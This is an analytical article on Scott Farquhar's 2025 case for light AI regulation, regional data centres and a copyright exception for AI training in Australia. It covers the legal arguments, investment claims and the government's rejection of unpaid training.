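# Scott Farquhar's case for light AI regulation and a copyright exception in Australia

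## Who is Scott Farquhar, and what AI economy did he propose for Australia?

Scott Farquhar is an Australian entrepreneur who co-founded the software company Atlassian and in 2025 became chair of the Tech Council of Australia, the country's main technology industry lobby group. That July he set out a plan for Australia to prosper from artificial intelligence (AI). He wanted the country to host data centres for its whole region and to loosen its copyright law so that developers could train AI on books, music and journalism. He thought existing law was broadly sufficient to regulate AI. Writers and musicians fought the copyright proposal, and the government ruled it out before the end of the year, but the argument continued through 2026.

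Farquhar met Mike Cannon-Brookes when both were students at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, and the two started Atlassian in the early 2000s. Its best-known products, Jira and Confluence, help teams track their work and share documents. The founders ran the company together until 31 August 2024, which Atlassian's *Shareholder Letter Q3 FY24* gave as Farquhar's last day as co-chief executive. He stayed on the board, and shareholders re-elected him on 1 December 2026, according to *Atlassian's CEO Keeps Buying the Stock, But Co-Founder Scott Farquhar Just Sold* (Ehsan, 2026).

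Farquhar succeeded Robyn Denholm as chair of the Tech Council of Australia in late March 2025 (Capital Brief, *Scott Farquhar to succeed Robyn Denholm as Tech Council of Australia chair*). Some reports mistakenly call him its chief executive. Damian Kassabgi held that job in 2025, and the Council chose Kate Cornick to succeed him from May 2026. Farquhar was still chair in February 2026, when the Council confirmed him as a director for three more years (IT Brief Australia, *Tech Council of Australia appoints new Chief Executive*, 2026). He is therefore probably still chair at the end of 2026, though a director's term does not guarantee it. The Council has more than 170 member companies, from Australian start-ups to global technology firms, and some of them stand to gain directly from what he asked for.

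### The argument of the Press Club address

Farquhar made his case at the National Press Club in Canberra on 30 July 2025. Farquhar (2025), in *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar on Australia's AI future and techno optimism*, told much of it through stories, so it helps to set the reasoning out bare:

1. Countries that take up a new technology early gain small leads, and these compound until rivals cannot catch up.
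2. AI is a technology of this kind, and no country has won yet.
3. Australia has what AI needs: energy, land, engineers, a strong legal system and a position close to Southeast Asia.
4. A few obstacles, which government can remove, hold Australia back.
5. So government should move fast and "pave the way".

This conclusion was a change of mind for Farquhar, who says that in 2014 he thought the best thing government could do for software companies was to leave them alone.

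Much of Farquhar's argument depends on his claim about early leads, which he supports with historical examples. Britain had accessible coal, which led to railways, which made coal even more accessible. Coal also led to steam power, steel, a navy and an empire. Singapore opened a container port in the 1970s, ahead of most of its neighbours, although four other ports in the region were also well placed. Sydney electrified its trains and built an underground line at the urging of the engineer John Bradfield, when electricity was expensive, seemed unsettling and threatened the jobs of steam locomotive workers.

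Farquhar's historical examples support adopting AI better than they support rushing to do it. New York opened its subway in 1904 and Sydney its first underground stations in 1926, so Farquhar was wrong to put Bradfield's underground a decade ahead of New York's. Sydney did well by adopting a technology that other cities had already proved, which is a reason to adopt AI but hardly a reason to race. Britain and Singapore are better examples, though Britain eventually lost its lead. Farquhar also chose them knowing how things turned out, and he did not mention any country that moved early and gained little.

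Farquhar asked the attorney-general to amend the Copyright Act "urgently". He asked unions to help create "tech trades", qualifications of six to twelve months for people who would build data centres or install batteries. These workers now face a four-year apprenticeship, though they may need only part of it. He also proposed "digital embassies", data centres on Australian soil that would hold other countries' data under those countries' own laws. And he wanted every level of government to open its services to outside software through application programming interfaces (APIs), the standard connections that let one program request data or actions from another. He complained that lawyers still copy and paste into court systems that have no APIs.

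With the connections in place, AI agents could handle each interaction with government. Farquhar's most detailed example is the building permit. A council would train an agent on every application it had ever received, including any changes made and the outcome. The agent would help officers decide within a week of filing, and the public could later use it to find out in minutes how likely a design was to be approved. Farquhar thought this could greatly increase the number of homes built without changing any law. It might well save applicants months of waiting and keep some from submitting designs that would be rejected. But it would not loosen a council's limits on height or density, and an agent trained on past decisions would learn the council's habits as well as its rules.

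He also urged governments to clear regulatory barriers to AI in health, education and defence. His example was a skin-cancer scanner made by MetaOptima, a company he told the audience he had invested in. He said little about AI law in general, except that current regulation was broadly fit for purpose and that uncertainty about future legislation was already deterring investors.

Three copyright terms recur in the debate that followed. A text-and-data-mining exception lets people copy protected works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. The broad version debated in Australia would require no payment and would cover AI training, the process of building a model by adjusting it on very large collections of text, images, sound or code. Fair use is an open-ended American defence to copyright infringement, which courts decide case by case on four factors. Fair dealing is Australia's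 narrower set of exceptions, limited to listed purposes such as research, news reporting, criticism and satire.

### Data centres without the copyright change

Farquhar's slogan for the data-centre plan was that Australia should "export megawatts as megabytes". He pointed out that Singapore had paused new data centres because it was running out of power and land, and that Australia has plenty of both. He put copyright first among the barriers. He said existing law discouraged companies from "training or hosting" models in Australia, and that fixing this alone could attract billions of dollars in foreign investment.

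Copyright affects training and hosting an AI model differently. To train a model, a developer copies an enormous number of works, and the law of the country where the copying takes place applies. A developer without licences therefore has a reason to train outside Australia. Hosting means running the finished model to answer people's requests. By then the developer has already done the bulk copying, often in another country, so it has a much weaker reason to avoid hosting in Sydney.

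Investments in 2025 and 2026 support this. In June 2025, a month before the speech, Amazon's cloud business committed A$20 billion over five years to data centres in Sydney and Melbourne. Prime Minister Albanese welcomed the money in *Amazon data centre investment in Australia* and said that it would let Australian organisations train as well as deploy AI models. In December 2025, after the government had ruled out the copyright exception, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed a memorandum with the Australian operator NEXTDC for a A$7 billion data centre in western Sydney. Ayres, Chalmers and Charlton announced it for the government in *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*. In 2026, Microsoft committed A$25 billion, its largest investment in the country, to computing capacity, cybersecurity and skills.

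Announced projects may not be built. A memorandum commits its signatories to little, and Business News Australia's *Microsoft pledges a $25b investment on Australian data centre and AI buildout* mentions that Google had reportedly paused its own A$20 billion plan because of tax.

The biggest proposal, a data centre campus of about 1.44 gigawatts near Dalby in Queensland, suggests that copyright may have little to do with the pace of construction. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, signed lease papers for the first stage in September 2026. The federal environment regulator cleared the project on 25 November. Sean (2026) calculates in *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* that this was 58 days after the referral. By then the local council had held the application for more than three months, and it had no deadline. The campaign group Lock the Gate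 counted 598 public submissions. Anthropic's lease also still had conditions to meet.

So the strong form of Farquhar's claim, that copyright law keeps AI companies from hosting in Australia, looks wrong, but he has a better case on training. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, reported in July 2026 that AI companies, including Anthropic, were offering tens of billions of dollars in data centres in exchange for the right to train on Australian work. The exception is evidently worth something to them. It is harder to say how much investment depends on it, because a company seeking a concession has good reason to call it essential even if it would build without one.

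The government also wants frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to be trained in Australia. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) described official efforts to achieve this, with the country's cyber chief pressing Anthropic and OpenAI. But the government now handles data centres and AI training separately. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the prime minister's department, proposed one set of requirements for large data centres and another set of conditions for AI training, including support for writers, artists and journalists. The paper also sets out nearly the same regional ambition as Farquhar's, that Australia, as a trusted security partner, could be "the infrastructure partner for our region".

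The government differs from Farquhar on the terms for data centres. Farquhar counted attractively priced green power among Australia's advantages. Albanese (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests*, a July speech at the University of Sydney, promised to legally require large data centres to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. He also promised rules on water. These duties address a real concern about household bills, but they also raise the cost of the data centre services that Farquhar proposed to export.

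Albanese also said Australia could be "much more than a data warehouse" for products made overseas, which concerns the plan's value rather than its feasibility. A country that hosts other people's computers earns construction work, electricity sales and some tax, while much of the profit goes to the companies that own the models. Local firms and AI experts pressed this point before a Senate committee in October 2026. Hendry (2026) reported in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* that they wanted the government to build domestic capability instead of relying only on American companies that train their models in Australia. In November a parliamentary committee took a middle position. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, it supported both data centres and frontier training, but with computing capacity reserved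 for domestic use and conditions on the companies that do the training.

### How a digital embassy would work

Governments prefer to keep their most sensitive records at home, under their own law. Farquhar reasoned that Australia could win the business of storing these records only if they stayed under the foreign government's law. A neighbouring country would rent or build a secure data centre in Australia and move its records there. Australia would agree, presumably by treaty, that the neighbour's law governed the records, so no Australian court or police force could order anyone to open them, much as police may not enter an embassy without permission. The neighbour would get cheaper power and faster construction than it could find elsewhere, and Australia would get the business.

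Estonia already has a data embassy, though Farquhar called the idea "bold and novel". In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state databases in a data centre there, with legal protection similar to an embassy's. The copies are a backup in case an attack or invasion disables the servers at home. Farquhar's proposal was much wider, because he offered it to every government in the region and to "every business that needs a Southeast Asian data centre".

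The objection that Australia would surrender control over machines that use its land, water and electricity is strongest when the scheme extends to business. Australia loses little if the data centre holds a foreign land registry. But if it holds a company's whole operation, Australian privacy law, court orders and copyright law would not apply inside it. Taken literally, the scheme would let an American developer train models in Queensland under American fair use without parliament amending the Copyright Act. Farquhar did not propose this. A treaty could prevent it by admitting only government records, and could keep planning, safety and energy law in force for the building. But a market limited to government records would be much smaller than the one he described.

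Foreign governments storing data in Australia would also have to worry about American law, which can oblige American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. A government that rented storage in Sydney from such a company would have Australia's promise not to access its data, but no such promise from the United States.

### The $115 billion and the $116 billion

The largest number in Farquhar's address was the $115 billion a year that he said the economy could gain, at most, by 2030 if Australian businesses simply adopted existing AI tools. He credited the estimate to Tech Council research. It comes from *Australia's Generative AI Opportunity*, a report that the Council published with Microsoft in July 2023. The report covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and adds together gains from improving existing industries and from new products and services. It estimated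 a gain of $45 billion to $115 billion a year by 2030, depending on how quickly businesses adopted the technology. Farquhar accurately said "up to" $115 billion, but he did not give the lower end of the range or mention that Microsoft, which co-published the report, sells AI tools.

The Council's figure is easily confused with the roughly $116 billion that the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, published in August 2025. The Commission looked at the following decade, not at 2030, and worked from an estimate that AI would raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over those ten years. In an economy of roughly $2.7 trillion, 4.3 per cent is about $116 billion. The figure therefore probably means that yearly output would be $116 billion higher once the whole gain had arrived. On that reading, the Commission's central estimate matches the Council's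 best case but arrives about five years later. If the figure is instead a running total over the decade, the Commission expected about a tenth as much per year as the Council's top figure.

On either reading, the $115 billion comes from using AI. An accounting firm in Perth that works faster with an AI model adds the same amount to Australian output whether the developer trained the model in the United States or in Queensland. The figure therefore supports Farquhar's advice that managers use AI daily, redesign their processes and rethink what they sell. It lends almost no support to the copyright exception he asked for in the same speech.

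### Jobs

Farquhar thinks AI will change work and that people should train for what comes next. He complained that Australians talk about "theoretical future job losses" and ignore current vacancies for electricians, plumbers, air-conditioning technicians and battery installers. He considered employers that hesitate the greater danger. In September 2025, The Canberra Times (2025) reported his warning that companies slow to adopt AI would be disrupted by quicker ones.

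The tech trades are a sensible answer to a shortage of construction workers, but a less obvious one to the job losses people fear from AI, which fall mainly on office work. A 50-year-old support agent may not want to install air conditioning, and building a data centre takes far more people than running it. Albanese had the same concern when he said Australia could not settle for a short-term construction boom.

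On the day of the address, Atlassian announced about 150 job cuts in customer support. The company denied that AI had directly replaced those roles. Farquhar was by then a director and no longer ran the business, but he had just put customer service first on his list of processes that companies should redesign with AI, and had described with pleasure how a virtual agent replaced his faulty smart ring over breakfast. The company's denial may be true, but companies that follow his advice could still need fewer support staff than before.

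In March 2026, Atlassian announced a much larger cut of about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. Cannon-Brookes said the savings would help pay for investment in AI, and accepted that AI was changing how many people the company needed in some areas.

So far, national job figures are more consistent with Farquhar's prediction of change than with a prediction of mass unemployment. Albanese cited a July 2026 analysis by the federal employment department, which found that some roles were changing but that graduate employment was high and software and technology jobs were growing. The national totals cannot show whether the growing firms have hired the people who lost their jobs at Atlassian.

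## Does his argument for training AI on copyright works without payment hold?

Farquhar made his copyright argument in the Press Club address and defended it on ABC television's *7.30* on 12 August 2025. Together, the two appearances give an argument in five steps:

1. Training AI on copyright works without permission is probably unlawful in Australia.
2. The United States and Europe permit it.
3. Developers therefore train their models abroad, and Australian creators earn nothing from it.
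4. Australia also loses investment worth billions of dollars.
5. So Australia should adopt fair use or a text-and-data-mining exception.

Farquhar is largely right about Australian law, and right that it does little for creators when the training happens overseas. He overstated how freely the United States and Europe permit training, and he offered no evidence for the billions he cited. Even if every premise were true, the argument would show only that Australia should make lawful training easier, not that developers should be able to use the works without paying.

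### What Australian law forbids

Farquhar told *7.30* that "all AI usage of mining or searching or going across data" was probably illegal in Australia, a remark quoted in The Guardian's *Scott Farquhar thinks Australia should let AI train for free* (2025). This claim is too broad, since a company can lawfully analyse its own records, or works whose owners have agreed. But several law firms agree with him that training on unlicensed works is probably illegal.

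The Copyright Act 1968 gives copyright owners the exclusive right to reproduce their work, and storing a digital copy counts as reproduction. Training usually involves making several copies. FB Rice's *Training AI in Australia* lists copying works into a dataset, holding them in memory or storage, and making temporary copies while preparing the data. The developer needs permission for each of these unless an exception applies.

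Fair dealing does not cover building a commercial product. The Act also allows some temporary copies made as part of a technical process, such as when a search engine stores web pages. Australian courts have not yet applied this rule to AI, according to Thomson Reuters' *Copyright and AI*, but a developer that kept a dataset for months would struggle to argue that the copy was temporary. MinterEllison, in *AI copyright litigation in Australia*, concluded that no current exception covers training as such.

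The law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2025) explained that Australia's Copyright Act covers only copying done in Australia, so if a developer copies a Hobart novelist's book in California, the novelist has little legal recourse in Australia.

Allens' *Enforcing IP against AI training across borders* (2025) discusses a British case that shows how hard it is to enforce copyright against models trained abroad. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, in London. Britain, like Australia, has no general fair use defence and no exception for commercial text and data mining, so Getty might have had a good case that the copying infringed its copyright. But it had trouble showing where the copying had happened, and dropped that claim during the trial. The judge decided that the finished model did not store copies of the photographs. If Australian courts took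 the same view, a developer could train a model abroad and then sell it in Australia without infringing copyright there.

Farquhar's case is strongest where he calls it "perverse" that copyright owners see no more money while Australia misses the economic benefit of training. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney who wants more AI regulation than he does, described much the same problem in the ADM+S Centre's *Expert calls for baseline AI regulation to protect creators* (2025). She said developers had trained most of the big models overseas without permission, and that a creator who sued in Australia would face a foreign defendant and might not be able to enforce a judgment.

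Creators still have something to sell, however. Miller, the head of News Corp Australia, pointed out in a late 2025 speech, *Newscorp's Michael Miller on 'the Big Steal'*, that his company was signing agreements with OpenAI in the United States while suing Perplexity, an AI search company, for using its journalism without paying. Developers pay for such agreements partly because they might lose in court. *Tech companies are stealing our books, music and films for AI*, a 2025 opinion piece in the Guardian, objected that an exception would let developers keep taking the works without the threat of legal action. An Australian exception would remove that threat only for training in Australia, which is also the only training Australian creators can now prevent.

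### How far the United States permits it

American judges weigh four factors when a developer claims fair use:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it creates something new instead of replacing the original;
- the nature of the copyright work;
- how much of it the developer used;
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

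Farquhar relied almost entirely on transformation, which is only part of the first factor in the US fair use test. The Guardian noted that the US Supreme Court has twice called the effect on the market the most important factor.

Two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers in June 2025, but they disagreed about whether competition from AI writing should count against the developers. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books and its scanning of printed books it had bought were fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. He dismissed the authors' fear of competition, comparing it to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Two days later Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison. He ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had brought too little evidence of harm to their sales, but he said that training without permission would be illegal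 in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

Anthropic then agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, roughly US$3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. Harlen (2025), in *AI versus artists*, put Anthropic's possible liability at US$75 billion had it lost. Because of the settlement, no higher court reviewed Alsup's ruling. The payment was for piracy, so it is a poor guide to what a licence to train should cost.

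By contrast, the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held on 29 September 2026 that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, when it trained a rival search tool on them. The ruling is limited because ROSS competed directly with Westlaw and the court distinguished its tool from generative AI, as the Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). It also does not bind courts in California, where authors have brought many of the cases against AI companies. Farquhar could easily accept the ruling, because he also objects to using someone's work to compete directly with them.

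The United States is more permissive than Australia, but its law is unsettled. The Australian Treasury (2026) told the treasurer this in March 2026, before he met Anthropic's chief executive, and counted 81 American lawsuits over AI and copyright. An Australian fair use law would leave the same questions open, and courts would have fewer local cases to draw on. A specific exception for training would do more to reduce the legal uncertainty that worried Farquhar.

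### Europe, and whether Australia is an outlier

European Union law does contain such an exception, but it lets owners opt out. Research organisations may mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Anyone else with lawful access may also mine works, even commercially, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For work published online, the owner must do this in a form software can read, such as an instruction in a website's code. A developer then needs permission, for which the owner can charge.

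Farquhar did not mention in his address that European law has an opt-out, which lets a newspaper refuse to have its work used for training or charge for it. The broad exception debated in Australia would not allow this. Creators dislike opt-outs too. Miller compared them to letting burglars into every house without a sign asking them to stay away, and said some web crawler operators ignored such requests. Opt-outs are also limited in practice because a songwriter can reserve rights on her own website but not on the many other sites that carry her lyrics, and opting out today does not remove a song from an existing model.

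Farquhar also said Australia was "out of sync with the rest of the world". Britain is in much the same position as Australia, and the Australian Treasury noted that in March 2026 the British government had moved away from its plan for a commercial exception with an opt-out. Singapore and Japan would have been better examples for him than Europe. The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future* names both among the places with broader exceptions than Australia's. Singapore allows commercial analysis of works and does not let copyright owners exclude it by contract. It also competes with Australia for the region's data centres, so Australia could plausibly lose some business because of the difference.

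### The recommendations of 2014 and 2016

Farquhar cited two official inquiries to show that his request was an old one, and both did recommend changing the law. The Australian Law Reform Commission's report *Copyright and the Digital Economy*, tabled in parliament in February 2014, proposed an American-style fair use exception, with a wider list of fair dealing purposes as the fallback. The commission thought courts should judge data mining under the general fair use test rather than a separate exception. The Productivity Commission also recommended fair use in its 2016 report *Intellectual Property Arrangements*.

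Neither inquiry recommended what the technology companies wanted in 2025, because under fair use a judge would still have asked whether a developer's copying harmed the market for the works. Both inquiries also took place years before ChatGPT, when data mining usually meant something like searching thousands of medical papers for a link between a drug and a side effect. That software did not write rival papers, whereas a model trained on novels can write novels, so the question of market harm is much harder now than it was for either inquiry.

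### "Transformative" use and Atlassian's own work

Farquhar made his moral argument most fully on *7.30*. He thought it was probably fair for a person to make a new song with an AI tool trained on other people's music, but not for the tool to copy an artist directly. When asked about artists who call the training theft, he said the benefits of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, outweighed those issues.

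The interviewer, Sarah Ferguson, asked Farquhar whether he would have minded if a new business had taken Atlassian's intellectual property without paying. According to Startup Daily's *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar says it's cool to lift Atlassian's IP* (2025), he said it would have been fair if the use was "transformative", but that using it to compete directly with him would be "an issue". He thought that using all the world's software to help people write better software was fair use.

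This answer is at least consistent, since he would apply his rule to himself. But Atlassian would lose less under that rule than a writer would. A software company can sell subscriptions without publishing its code, so AI developers cannot easily train on it. A novelist has to publish the whole book to earn anything from it.

A bigger difficulty is that Farquhar's two tests can give different results. A model that produces background music for advertisements without imitating any particular composer would pass the test of not copying an artist directly. But if advertisers stop hiring the composers whose recordings it learned from, it competes with them and may fail his other test. In a passage that The Guardian quoted, the US Copyright Office warned that AI output could "dilute the market" even when it did not closely resemble any one work. APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters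 and composers, had already forecast in its 2024 report *AI and Music* that AI would put 23 per cent of their income at risk by 2028. The organisation has a financial interest in the issue, and its forecast does not separate the effect of unpaid training from the effect of AI music in general. A model trained entirely on licensed songs would also compete with composers, though some of them would have been paid.

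Atlassian has since faced this competition itself. In early 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an AI tool for office work, and software companies, including Atlassian, lost billions of dollars in market value, according to an Australian Financial Review article that the Australian Treasury attached to its brief. The fall shows how a general tool can threaten a business without copying its product, which is what many artists fear, though it is not evidence that Anthropic used anything belonging to Atlassian.

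Farquhar compared AI training to artists taking inspiration from earlier artists. Ferguson replied that those artists had at least bought the album. Alsup made a similar distinction when he accepted Anthropic's use of books it had bought but rejected its library of pirated books. However, buying one copy of every album would be a modest expense for an AI company and would not satisfy musicians who want a licence fee.

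### Consent and payment

Peter Garrett, the Midnight Oil singer and former Labor minister, campaigned in August 2025 against training AI on copyright works without payment. In *Sky News First Edition*, the presenter interviewing Senator James Paterson (2025) said Garrett's position was that AI companies should pay for music, art and news instead of mining them for free. Annabelle Herd runs the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA), which represents record companies. In *Australia should not capitulate to Big Tech on copyright*, she also called for AI companies to pay artists and rights holders.

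Writers have less financial security. They earn an average of about $18,500 a year from writing, according to Grundy's *The Productivity Commission is floating AI copyright exemptions*. Sophie Cunningham, then chair of the Australian Society of Authors, said most writers do not receive wages "but they do have copyright". The society's chief executive, Lucy Hayward, said an exception would give technology companies "a free pass" to profit while creators got nothing.

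Farquhar's answer that the benefits outweigh the harm does not address payment. The benefits of a new hospital outweigh the cost of its bricks, but the brickmaker still gets paid. An economist on Farquhar's side could reply that songs, unlike bricks, are not used up. A model can learn from a song without leaving less of it for anyone else, and charging for existing songs will not produce more of them. This is a good argument for existing songs but a weaker one for future songs, because people who expect less income may write fewer of them. Burrowes (2025) argues in *Our new robot overlords need a better spokesman* that payment would create new markets and give people a reason to produce more work, and that Farquhar never addressed this.

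Paying writers is also not the same as getting their consent. Grundy cites a study in which Australian writers overwhelmingly opposed the use of their work to train AI, and some would presumably refuse at any price. A rule that lets developers use everything for a set fee would pay these writers but still allow their work to be used against their wishes.

Consent is even harder to get for Indigenous culture. Grundy points to Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, the stories, designs and knowledge that belong to a community. Copyright already protects this material poorly, because it usually belongs to an individual or company and, for most works, ends 70 years after the creator's death. An exception would weaken the control communities do have. An opt-out might not help, because the person entitled to opt out could be a photographer who took a picture of a sacred design, not the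 community it belongs to. These communities need better protection than copyright gives them, whatever Australia decides about AI training.

### Evidence for the billions

Farquhar gave no calculation for his claim that changing copyright law "could unlock billions of dollars" of foreign investment. Miller pointed to the word "could" and asked why the technology lobby had put so little effort into measuring the benefit. The Copyright Agency's *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025) denied that Australia needed an exception to develop AI or host data centres. The agency collects licence fees for writers and publishers, so it has its own financial interest in the answer.

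Better evidence appeared in 2026. Treasury officials wrote that Anthropic would call its investment "contingent on clarity of copyright settings", according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin cited reports that the plan was worth up to US$15 billion. In September Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said her company could not build a training centre in Australia under the existing law, according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI's Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026).

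These companies were bargaining, but the sums make Farquhar's "billions" believable. The sums do not justify letting AI companies train on copyright works without payment, because Anthropic was asking for less than that. It wanted clarity about its obligations and had not sought an outright exemption, according to the Treasury note reported in Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic push Australia for 'conditional' AI training approval* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic told a parliamentary inquiry it would consider conditions "designed to support the future of Australian creators". If Anthropic would invest on those terms, Australia could get the money without letting AI companies use the works for free.

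### Licensing from millions of owners

The best defence of an exception is that nobody can license everything a leading AI model learns from. The chief executive of Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group, argued in The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026) that a company could sign every licence on offer and still face lawsuits from owners it could not identify or reach. Its training data would come from all over the world, far beyond what Australian licences cover. If it used only works that were easy to license, its model would fall behind.

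Anthropic raised the same problem with the government, citing a "long tail" of small rights holders. Suppose a dataset contains work by ten million owners, and finding and signing each one costs $50. The developer would spend $500 million before paying any owner, and many owners would be owed less than the $50 spent reaching them. Weatherall agreed that getting all the licences could be impossible, even for someone who wanted to train responsibly, because no central system exists.

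This is a strong objection to negotiating with every owner but a much weaker one to paying them, since a central body could collect one fee and share it out, as music royalty societies have long done. Griffith, in *Scott Farquhar's AI copyright dilemma*, complained that Farquhar had offered a choice between giving up copyright and falling behind, when developers could pay a reasonable fee. The Good Ancestors proposal would also charge developers for a permit to train, and set up a separate fund for creators. Sharing money among millions of people would be imprecise and expensive, and some would get very little, but still more than under an exception without payment.

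The Strategist suggests, however, that AI companies worry less about the price of a licence than about the precedent. By buying an Australian licence, a company would concede that a market for training data exists, and American copyright owners could then argue that unpaid training deprives them of that market. The fear may be exaggerated, because Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm, and AI companies already buy some licences in the United States. But higher courts could disagree with the two judges, and the companies have far more at stake in America than in Australia. A company worried about the precedent might turn down even a cheap and simple Australian licence, in which case a licensing system would not bring Australia the training centres Farquhar wants.

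## Did Australia accept his copyright proposal?

The Australian government rejected half of Farquhar's proposal. On 26 October 2025 it ruled out an exception that would let AI developers train on copyright works without permission or payment, and it has repeated this several times since. It has not decided whether developers who pay may train without asking each copyright owner. Ministers spent much of 2026 on that question and plan to publish draft legislation in early 2027.

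### The Productivity Commission's question

The Productivity Commission only asked for views in its interim report on data and digital technology, published days after Farquhar's Press Club address, though many people in 2025 believed it had recommended free AI training on copyrighted work. MinterEllison lists the report's three options: leave the law alone, make licensing easier (for example through collecting societies, which license works and collect fees for many owners), or add a fair dealing exception for text and data mining. Even the exception would not have permitted all such mining, since fair dealing protects only uses that a court would consider fair. Commissioner Stephen King told a Senate hearing in September that copyright was a case study, chosen to show why the government should check existing laws for gaps.

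Creators saw the question as a threat. The Australian Society of Authors (2025) opposed any exception in its submission and proposed a code of conduct instead. The Australian Council of Trade Unions, the national union body, warned of "rampant theft". Its secretary, Sally McManus, announced at the government's economic roundtable later in August that unions and the Tech Council had agreed to look for a way to pay creators. The Tech Council was more cautious and spoke of further talks. Even so, talks about payment fell short of the copyright exception that Farquhar, its chair, had asked for three weeks earlier.

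The Commission's final report, in December 2025, advised the government to wait three years before making any copyright exception for AI, according to the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of film, music and publishing groups. In that time the government would monitor licensing markets and creators' incomes, and it would hold a review if problems remained. The Commission had not rejected an exception on principle, but Farquhar could no longer cite its support for a change he called urgent.

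### The decision of October 2025

By then the government had already ruled out the exception. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced the decision in a media release, *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*. She wanted creators to have certainty and Australia to pursue AI by working with its creative industries "rather than at their expense". The release did not mention data centres or foreign investment, so it did not address Farquhar's economic claim.

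The decision went against the Tech Council and the Business Council of Australia, as Limelight's *Australian Government rules out Text and Data Mining exception for AI training* reported, and against OpenAI and Google, which had also asked for exemptions, according to iTnews' *Government rules out AI training exemption in copyright laws*. Rowland sent three questions to the Copyright and AI Reference Group, a standing forum of technology companies, creators' organisations, academics and officials:

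- Should the Copyright Act set up a paid collective licensing scheme for AI, or should licensing stay voluntary?
- How should copyright apply to material that people make with AI?
- Would a small claims forum make it cheaper for creators to enforce their rights?

In an ABC radio interview the next morning, the presenter asked Rowland twice whether an author who did not want her books used at all could prevent it. Rowland replied that the Act offered ways to do so, but that people disputed whether the law was clear enough. She said the reference group would look at the issue, but would not give a date. The government had decided that creators should be paid, but had not decided whether they could refuse to let their work be used.

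Capital Brief described the episode as a "trial by fire" for the Tech Council under Farquhar, and called the result a temporary end to the first of many battles. In December, BSA (2025), a software trade association whose members have included Atlassian, told the Attorney-General's Department that current law could hinder AI development without an explicit exception. The government repeated that it was not considering one in its April 2026 response to a Senate inquiry, quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026).

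### Four ways to use one novel

Suppose a Hobart novelist owns the copyright in her book, and a developer wants to copy it in Australia to train a model. The outcome depends on which of four rules applies.

| Rule | Whom must the developer ask? | Can she refuse? | Who sets the price? | Who gets the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free exception | Nobody | No | There is no price | Nobody |
| Statutory licence | Nobody, but it must pay | No | A collecting society and the developer, or the Copyright Tribunal if they disagree | The society, which passes on her share |
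| Extended collective licensing | A collecting society | Usually, by opting out | The society and the developer, possibly with review by the Tribunal | The society, which owes her a share even if she never joined |
| Voluntary licence | The novelist | Yes | The novelist and the developer | The novelist |

Australia already has statutory licences. A school, for example, may copy a chapter of a book without asking the copyright owner, and pays a collecting society for the right. MinterEllison gives the usual reason for these licences, which is the cost of dealing with every owner separately.

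A copyright society ordinarily licenses the works of its own members. Under extended collective licensing, Parliament also lets it license everyone else's works of the same kind. For books, the society would probably be the Copyright Agency, which had 40,000 members according to *Copyright protections for Australian creators* (2025). The novelist could withdraw her book, but she would first have to know about the scheme. If she did nothing, the developer could use her book, which it could not do under a voluntary licence.

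Matulionyte, in *AI, Copyright and Collective Licensing*, writes that both schemes promise to pay owners and give developers a one-stop shop. That would address Anthropic's complaint about the many small owners, but it might not pay those owners much. If a developer paid $50 million and the society divided it equally among two million books, the novelist would get $25, less the society's costs.

Voluntary licensing is the current law and gives an author the most control, though in practice she may have less than the table suggests. Many authors sign over rights to a publisher, which may then decide whether to license the book and owe her only a share of the money. A developer who finds dealing with her too much trouble can also leave the book out, so she keeps control but earns nothing.

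### Why the question came back in 2026

So (2026) reports in *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* that Anthropic wanted Australia to be its second training base. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met politicians, financiers and data centre developers there in March and April, when the company was asking for certainty about copyright. In May, 18 media organisations, including News Corp, Nine and the ABC, signed a joint statement against relaxing the government's position.

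Farquhar raised the copyright issue again on 2 June, at an Australian Financial Review conference on AI. He said no one could train a model in Australia by making a deal with "five media companies" or with Australian recording artists. He warned that data centres would go elsewhere unless the government resolved the issue soon.

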